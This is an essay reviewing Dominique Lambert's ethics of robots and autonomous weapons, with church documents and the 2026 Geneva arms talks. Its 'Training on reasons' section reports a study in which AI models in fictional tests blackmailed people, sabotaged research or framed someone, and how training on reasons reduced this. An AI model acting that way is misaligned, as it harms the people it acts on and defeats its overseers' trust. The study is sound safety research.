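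A machine could instead learn norms from examples. Lambert objects that it would learn what is usual, which may be wrong, and he points to programs that were exposed to racist talk and soon treated it as normal. A human teacher could guide the learning by the bioethical principles of doing good, doing no harm and being just. But the teacher would have to rank these principles and measure how well each action satisfied them, which Lambert thinks may be arbitrary or impossible.

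Lambert's last argument concerns what Aristotle called prudence, the practical judgement of what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished it from mathematical reasoning, and Lambert adds that people sometimes have to depart from a rule to preserve its spirit. Suppose a care robot has a rule never to open the door to strangers at night. If a stranger knocked because he had seen smoke, a prudent person would open the door despite the rule. Lambert also quotes the French jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty, who wrote that justice needs doubt, because doubt sometimes leads a court to refrain from punishing.

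The claim about utilitarianism is wrong, because a programmer can also write duties as constraints. The program then discards every action that breaks a duty and picks the most useful one that remains. A care robot programmed never to send out medical data without consent would not weigh privacy against convenience, because sending the data would already be ruled out. Lambert himself wants people to set limits that a machine may not cross. If duties conflict, every available action may break one, and somebody must have decided beforehand which duty gives way.

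Lambert's argument about prudence still holds after this correction, because someone or something must still decide whether an action falls under a duty. For example, the robot might tell a daughter that her mother has skipped her pills. Whether this counts as disclosing medical data may depend on what the mother agreed to a year ago and whether she has developed dementia since. Lambert knows that logicians have formal systems for obligation and permission, but he argues that they do not capture the whole of such a judgement.

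### Training on reasons

Developers can now train a language model on written principles and the reasons for them, a method Lambert did not discuss in 2017. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Anthropic's Claude models. They put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

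The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples did at least as well, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave thoughtful advice. Claude drafted that advice, then rewrote it to agree with Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why.

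Part of this supports Lambert. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction. This is very close to Lambert's fear that machines will absorb whatever is common in their surroundings. The remedy also needed a teacher with chosen principles, as he said it would. But the teaching material was ordinary prose, without a numerical score for each principle, and its effects carried over to situations quite unlike the examples. Lambert thought prudence required a person, but some of its functions now seem trainable.

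Lambert can reply with his own point that "to mimic" moral behaviour is not to become a moral agent. The experiments give this some support, since the reasons in the training examples were explanations for the user, not the model's internal reasoning. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believed and what "you" believe, a gap that would raise doubts about a person's sincerity.

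However, the reply concerns what the machine is, while a patient who gets her pills from a robot needs to know how often it will make a mistake or deceive her. A robot that reliably imitated a good nurse would serve her better than a sincere but careless nurse. Lambert does say that a machine generally does no better than a person in moral dilemmas, but that is a claim about performance, which experiments can test and future machines may overturn.

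The experiments do not settle whether the models are reliable either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misbehaviour tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations they did not test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's developers had trained it on scenarios resembling the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Somebody must still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and Lambert is right that an algorithm cannot take over responsibility for that decision.

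### Civilian robots

Lambert accepts innovative machines in civilian life, but he also writes that the problem of unpredictability extends to "any system capable of injuring a person". Taken literally, this remark would cast doubt on many civilian machines, including self-driving cars and robots that lift patients. He does not say where to draw the line, but his examples suggest that it depends on who might suffer harm and whether someone has knowingly accepted the risk.

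One of these is the aircraft that takes over from its pilots after a physical or mental breakdown. The machine overrules the pilot only if the pilot is conscious and flying dangerously. That seems to conflict with Lambert's insistence elsewhere in the report that a machine may advise a political or military authority but never impose a decision on it. He can reconcile the two positions because the airline and the regulator would approve the takeover in advance, for a narrow purpose, and answer for it. They would also answer for a false alarm, such as the system mistaking a legitimate emergency descent for an attempt to crash.

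Space robots, which spare astronauts danger, are an easier case. A probe that acted unexpectedly on a distant planet might ruin an expensive mission, but it would probably not hurt anyone.

Lambert worried about care robots that store private information, and these robots also raise difficulties under EU data protection law. Poullet explains that the law places most duties on whoever decides why and how the data are processed. With a care robot at home, that could be the patient who uses it or the manufacturer who controls its software. The cameras also record visitors who never consented. Pictures of a living room may become medical data because the robot uses them for care. The robot may legally collect only necessary data, but learning systems work by collecting widely and looking for correlations. Poullet suggests placing more of the duty on designers, since a hospital can hardly check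 how the robot works inside.

Care robots can threaten dignity as well as privacy. The European Parliament warned that replacing people with robots could "dehumanise" care, but added that robots could do routine tasks and leave staff more time for patients. Lambert draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in meeting the face of another person, and says that civilian robotics often neglects this encounter. He also sides with Laurence Devillers, a specialist in social robotics who wants robots designed to keep people from confusing them with human beings. Whether a care robot leaves its owner lonelier will depend largely on how nurses and relatives use the time it saves them, and Lambert offers no evidence about that.

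Lambert uses high-speed trading as his example of fascination, in which people admire a machine's performance so much that they hand over their decisions to it. He claims that such trading drains the real economy in favour of a virtual one, but gives no figures. He notes that several governments have regulated the speed of transactions, which fits his theory because nobody can supervise a trade that is over in a fraction of a second. His criticism of risk-assessment programs is more precise. He says they may neglect very rare but catastrophic events, and that users who trust the results forget that this assumption was the designers' choice.

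### The EU bishops and the Vatican

Like Lambert's report, COMECE's paper defines a robot by the same three parts and holds that ultimate responsibility always lies with humans. But its two footnotes citing his work concern the use of robots to spare workers danger, especially in policing and the military, and the idea that robotisation goes with a wish to escape human limits. On legal personality, the documented borrowing is by Lambert, who quotes COMECE's 2017 submission. COMECE later cites the same text.

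COMECE says more than Lambert's report about the common good in civilian life. It fears that robots will take the simple jobs through which young and unskilled people enter the labour market, and it wants fair access to the benefits. These concerns are closer to the social inequality Lambert mentions in the book's introduction.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, also reserves moral agency for human beings. It offers more of a remedy for the dilution of responsibility than Lambert does. The Vatican admits that deep neural networks make it hard to establish who is responsible, and it asks for accountability at every stage of a decision, including from users. This would help with Poullet's surgical robot, where a search for a single culprit is likely to fail.

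The Vatican also says that people should never delegate decisions about a patient's treatment to AI. Lambert similarly says that people cannot delegate "vital decisions" to objects. Read strictly, these rules would conflict with the use of an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without waiting for a person's approval, and with Lambert's own aircraft example. They make more sense if they require a person to decide when, and for what purpose, a machine may act alone.

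The main text of *Antiqua et Nova* does not name Lambert. One of the two Vatican departments that issued it took over the work of the Pontifical Council for Culture, which he had advised, so his ideas may have reached the document that way. But Catholic authors who read Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas could easily reach the same conclusions without him.

Lambert is firmer about future machines than COMECE, the Parliament or the Vatican. He holds that a machine cannot "in any case" become a morally responsible agent. COMECE says that robots cannot reflect critically "at least in its present phase of development", and the Parliament placed responsibility on humans "at least at the present stage". The Vatican writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, although it reserves moral agency itself for persons. Lambert's position commits him to a disputed view of freedom, but he would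 not have to revise his rule about who answers for a machine each time a more capable one appeared.

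## Military robots and autonomous weapons

In the book's introduction, Lambert discusses war only briefly and does not say which weapons, if any, he would prohibit. His case against autonomous weapons comes from the 2017 report, in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume.

### The ban on innovative weapons

In 2017 Lambert wanted states to ban the research and development of innovative armed robots, whose programming or learning escapes human control. Such a machine might leave its assigned area or redefine its own objectives. He thinks no responsible political or military leader could accept a weapon that might exceed its orders. He also appeals to the law of war, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants. An unpredictable machine might start targeting civilians because this brought a military advantage.

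Distinguishing legitimate targets from people who must not be attacked is hard even for a predictable machine. Lambert gives the example of a fighter who is surrendering but still holds his gun, without threatening anyone. A soldier might recognize the surrender at once, while a program that looks for armed men might fire.

Lambert's argument that responsible leaders would never want such weapons has a limit, because a treaty would then mainly matter for leaders who are less responsible, or frightened enough to take the risk. He also thinks it could be irresponsible to use human troops whose poor training makes them unreliable. That is fair, but by the same standard a learning weapon might become acceptable after long and realistic testing. Lambert could answer that no test reveals everything a machine may do if it goes on learning in the field. That answer would be weaker if the weapon's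 makers froze its program before deployment.

The scope of the ban is uncertain. In one passage of his conclusion, Lambert defines the banned weapons as those that nobody pilots or supervises and whose programming or learning nobody controls. In another, he would ban all innovative armed robots, including those with a human supervisor. The wider ban fits the rest of the report better, because he counts only strong supervision as meaningful, and strong supervision requires control of the machine's programming and learning as well as its conduct.

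Lambert is less clear about a weapon that follows a fixed program but attacks without a supervisor. He calls the absence of supervision over a lethal system "extremely problematic" and says that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects, but his explicit ban does not include this weapon. This omission matters because such a weapon can select and attack targets by itself, so it fits the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

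Some opponents of a moratorium say it would hold back research that could benefit humanity. Lambert replies that a state can ban innovative weapons and still promote research on innovative civilian machines. The treaty against chemical weapons, for example, has not stopped civilian chemistry. However, that treaty also subjects the chemical industry to inspections, and Lambert proposed nothing similar in 2017. He notes that information about robots is easy to find, that many engineering teams could build armed ones, and that hackers could divert them. The civilian research his ban allows would also make it harder to enforce, because software that guides a delivery drone through a town could guide an armed drone too.

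### Commanders, swarms and distance

Lambert asks where an autonomous weapon would stand in the military hierarchy, whether low-ranking soldiers would have to follow its directions, and who could oppose its "decisions". He thinks armies need a classic chain of command to keep the aims of an operation in view and to identify the people responsible. He also holds that a commander must never have to accept the results of a machine's actions if he would not have consented to those actions in conscience.

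An army could settle part of this by rule, for instance by giving every officer the right to stop the machine, but that right is of little use without time to exercise it. Lambert points out that a supervisor may react too slowly to prevent a harmful action and may only observe the damage. He therefore urges great caution even with supervised weapons. This is one of his best points, because it applies to weapons that officially have a person in charge. It also exposes a weakness in his own classification. He counts a robot as supervised if a person has an opportunity to intervene, but he does not say how much time that person needs.

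Swarms are the hardest case for the ban. An attacker could send so many robots at once that they overwhelmed a country's defences and people could not respond on every front. A state that feared such an attack might stockpile autonomous robots to deter it, which would give its rivals a reason to do the same. Lambert compares this with nuclear deterrence, but expects the new arms race to be faster and harder to control because the technology spreads easily and improves quickly. Irresponsible armed groups might also obtain the weapons. He thinks states could agree fairly easily to give up weapons that might attack their owners, but much less easily to give up those they regard as protection against a swarm.

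This is a good argument for a common ban, but it gives a state little reason to disarm alone. If its rivals built swarms, its citizens would be in danger even if it had behaved well. Lambert did not solve this problem in 2017.

Governments may also present robots as a way to fight with few deaths, but Lambert argues that the country under attack will still have victims, probably including civilians. Its fighters may turn to terrorism or hide military sites near hospitals and homes. Even if both sides had robots, he expects that each side would eventually attack people, because losing cheap machines would not matter enough.

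To support this argument, Lambert cites reports by Amnesty International and by law clinics at Stanford and New York University on American drone strikes in Pakistan. But pilots flew those drones remotely, so the reports are evidence about one-sided war from a distance, whether or not the weapons are autonomous. He also predicted that armed robots would almost always serve an advanced nation against poorly equipped groups. Russia and Ukraine have since used drones against each other on a vast scale, which makes that prediction look doubtful.

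Lambert argues that long-range weapons already allow an attacker to kill without seeing the victims, which can create a feeling of impunity. An autonomous weapon also cuts the contact between the attacker and the weapon. Lambert insists that the attacker remains responsible, but thinks the attacker may no longer feel that he took part in the killing. Lambert finds something hypocritical in wanting to kill without appearing personally involved.

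Critics reply that high-altitude bombing is just as remote and just as unworthy of human beings. Lambert largely agrees, saying that a napalm attack from a low-flying fighter respects human dignity no more than an attack by innovative robots does. He therefore bases his objection on what the attacker does, which is to empty his own action of human content and avoid responsibility for it, rather than on the indignity of being killed by a machine. A bomber crew may never see a face, but somebody chose that target on that day and can explain the choice, whereas a person who launches an autonomous weapon may have chosen only an area and a type of target.

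Lambert adds that anti-personnel mines already have this fault to some extent. The comparison clarifies his point, but it also supports a wider ban than he proposes. A mine does not learn or innovate, and everyone knows it will explode when stepped on. If the severed contact makes a weapon wrong, human control of its programming does not make it acceptable, and the ban should cover every weapon that selects its own victims.

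### Robots without hatred

One objection to Lambert's position is that robots might behave better than soldiers. He attributes it to "some engineers" and names the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Fear, anger and a desire for revenge can lead soldiers to commit atrocities. A properly programmed machine would feel none of these and would not retaliate against civilians. It would also have no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target.

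Lambert concedes that this may be true in some cases. But he says armed machines can malfunction or give too much weight to military advantage. He is more troubled by the loss of confidence in human beings that he sees behind the proposal. He believes that moral and legal education can prevent torture, rape and other abuses even in critical situations, and that a well-trained soldier can then act as a "fuse" that cuts off blind violence.

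Lambert also wants to leave room for compassion and forgiveness, which he regards as modest but real barriers to violence. Soldiers who meet their enemies may recognise their suffering, but using robots removes that opportunity. For the same reason, he wants people, not only robots, to take part in operations after a war, when both sides must rebuild trust. He fears that surveillance robots could let a victor withdraw its troops but continue a kind of remote occupation.

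Lambert gives no evidence of how often moral education works or how often trained soldiers stop an atrocity. Soldiers with legal training have committed war crimes. If reliable tests showed that a robot killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, confidence in human beings would be a poor reason to reject it.

A better argument for the idea of the fuse is that a government planning to carry out a massacre with soldiers needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, delay or report the order. With robots, it would need far fewer people. This argument does not depend on soldiers behaving better than robots on average. Engineers could program the robots to refuse unlawful orders, but the same government could make the engineers remove that safeguard.

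### High-intensity combat

Lambert returned to the swarm problem in his 2022 paper *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*. He wrote it as an associate researcher at CReC, the research centre of the French military academy at Saint-Cyr. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the army's official position. Lambert uses "high intensity" in a special sense, to mean combat between potentially very large numbers of machines that exchange data at high frequency, move very fast and may strike in several places at once. He says that controlling the defence against such an attack far exceeds human powers of thought and perception.

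A state that renounces autonomous defences may leave its citizens unprotected, which Lambert considers a serious moral problem, but a state that builds them may lose control of them. He refuses both to answer barbarity with barbarity and to ignore the threat. He wants states to try first to control the new weapons through diplomacy. He quotes the French general Vincent Desportes, who argues that superior technology affects only the technical and tactical levels of war, while states win wars at the operational, strategic and political levels.

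If prevention fails, Lambert allows robotic systems with considerable autonomy, but only to protect people and installations. Such a system may do things its operator did not strictly prescribe, but people must limit its possible behaviour to fit their military and political intentions, and may never leave those limits to the system's "pure inventiveness". The defence must also spare non-combatants, use proportionate force and take precautions before each attack.

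Lambert also requires a continuing link between the system and the authority that uses it. The link may be direct or consist of a carefully planned division of work between people and machines. Either way, somebody must be able to answer for what the system does. He calls this the "permanent preservation of the meaning of actions", meaning that a system to which people have delegated power must still carry out what they intended.

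This is consistent with the 2017 ban. Lambert still rejects weapons that could escape human control, and he warns against letting a system adapt to the enemy through unsupervised learning. In 2017 he had also allowed for limits that people set in advance.

But Lambert has loosened his idea of meaningful control. In 2017 he thought it required at least strong supervision, which includes being able to intervene while the machine acts. He still asks for effective and meaningful supervision in 2022, but the attacks he describes may leave no time to intervene, so people would have to exercise much of their control beforehand. He also accepts preparing for swarms as a legitimate part of defence in 2022, though in 2017 he treated it mainly as a temptation that could start an arms race.

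Fewer systems may meet Lambert's conditions than he suggests, because of the unpredictable collective behaviour he warns about. A larger attack requires more defending machines, and more machines make it harder to guarantee that the group will stay within its limits, even if each machine would do so alone. An automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles could probably meet the conditions, but a large defensive swarm probably could not, although swarms are the threat he is writing about.

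Lambert ends the paper with three minimum requirements, the last of which is that states develop defences of the kind just described. The first is an international legal mechanism to review highly autonomous weapons before anyone builds them. His model is Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. He says the review should also apply the Martens clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and the public conscience protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

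The other requirement is international cooperation on intelligence, with extensive use of AI to detect threats. Lambert wants this cooperation to be as open as possible, because a closed club of powerful countries could create new tensions. He suggests adapting the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty. This begins to address the enforcement problem he left open in 2017, but the analogy is weak because sensors can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion far away, whereas an autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one and differ only in its software.

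### *Magnifica humanitas* and the Geneva conference

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) about AI. He writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His rule is broader than Lambert's ban because it applies whether or not people control the machine's programming and learning. It therefore covers a weapon with a fixed program and no supervisor, which Lambert did not clearly prohibit.

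Much of Leo XIV's reasoning resembles Lambert's. He argues that moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another person. He fears that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, contrary to the principle that force must be a last resort. He calls the theory of "just war" outdated, but upholds the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. He also thinks it is important to instil values and sound judgement in AI as far as possible, which Lambert showed little enthusiasm for.

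Leo XIV then sets out criteria for judging military AI. The people who design, train, authorise and use it must be identifiable and accountable. Speed and efficiency must never be the supreme reason for an irreversible decision. Armies must also distinguish civilians from combatants. He warns that technologies which let people attack without seeing a human face lower the moral threshold of conflict. He concludes from these criteria that records must allow investigators to reconstruct each decision, that humans must have effective control of lethal force, and that an international framework must restrain the arms race.

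The criterion about speed partly conflicts with Lambert's 2022 paper, which allows autonomous defences because people may be too slow. The two positions are compatible if the defences destroy only unmanned machines. If an attack included crewed aircraft, a system that fired autonomously would kill people, which Leo XIV's rule would forbid. Leo XIV also warns that people can quickly turn defensive technology to attack, which makes Lambert's condition of purely defensive use hard to guarantee.

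Leo XIV returned to the subject on 30 October, before the CCW's review conference in November. He urged the states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had called for negotiations on a binding treaty. They warned that machines might soon select human targets on their own, which they said would cross a "moral red line".

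The Holy See submitted its own paper to the conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons, with a specific ban on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See wanted a binding treaty that would include this ban and regulate the remaining systems. It also renewed its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for AI.

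The Holy See's proposal depends on whom a weapon may harm, while Lambert's ban depends on what people can control and foresee. The proposal is easier to apply in one respect, because inspectors would not have to decide whether anyone understands a neural network. A system that shot down missiles over the open sea could remain legal under regulation. But the clause on accidental casualties could prohibit many more weapons, since an attack on a vehicle or building that looks empty may kill someone inside.

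The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the final agreement came on Saturday the 21st. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the states agreed to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but did not succeed. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one state can block an agreement.

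In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Stanciuc reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

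The result supports Lambert's expectation that military interest would make agreement difficult. ABC News reported that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer restrictions. The result does not refute his claim that no responsible state would accept weapons it could not control, because a government may want reliable weapons and still refuse a treaty that restricts them.

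According to campaigners, most countries support work towards a treaty, and they could negotiate one outside the convention. Governments did this in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would do little to ease the fear of swarm attacks that Lambert expected to drive the arms race.
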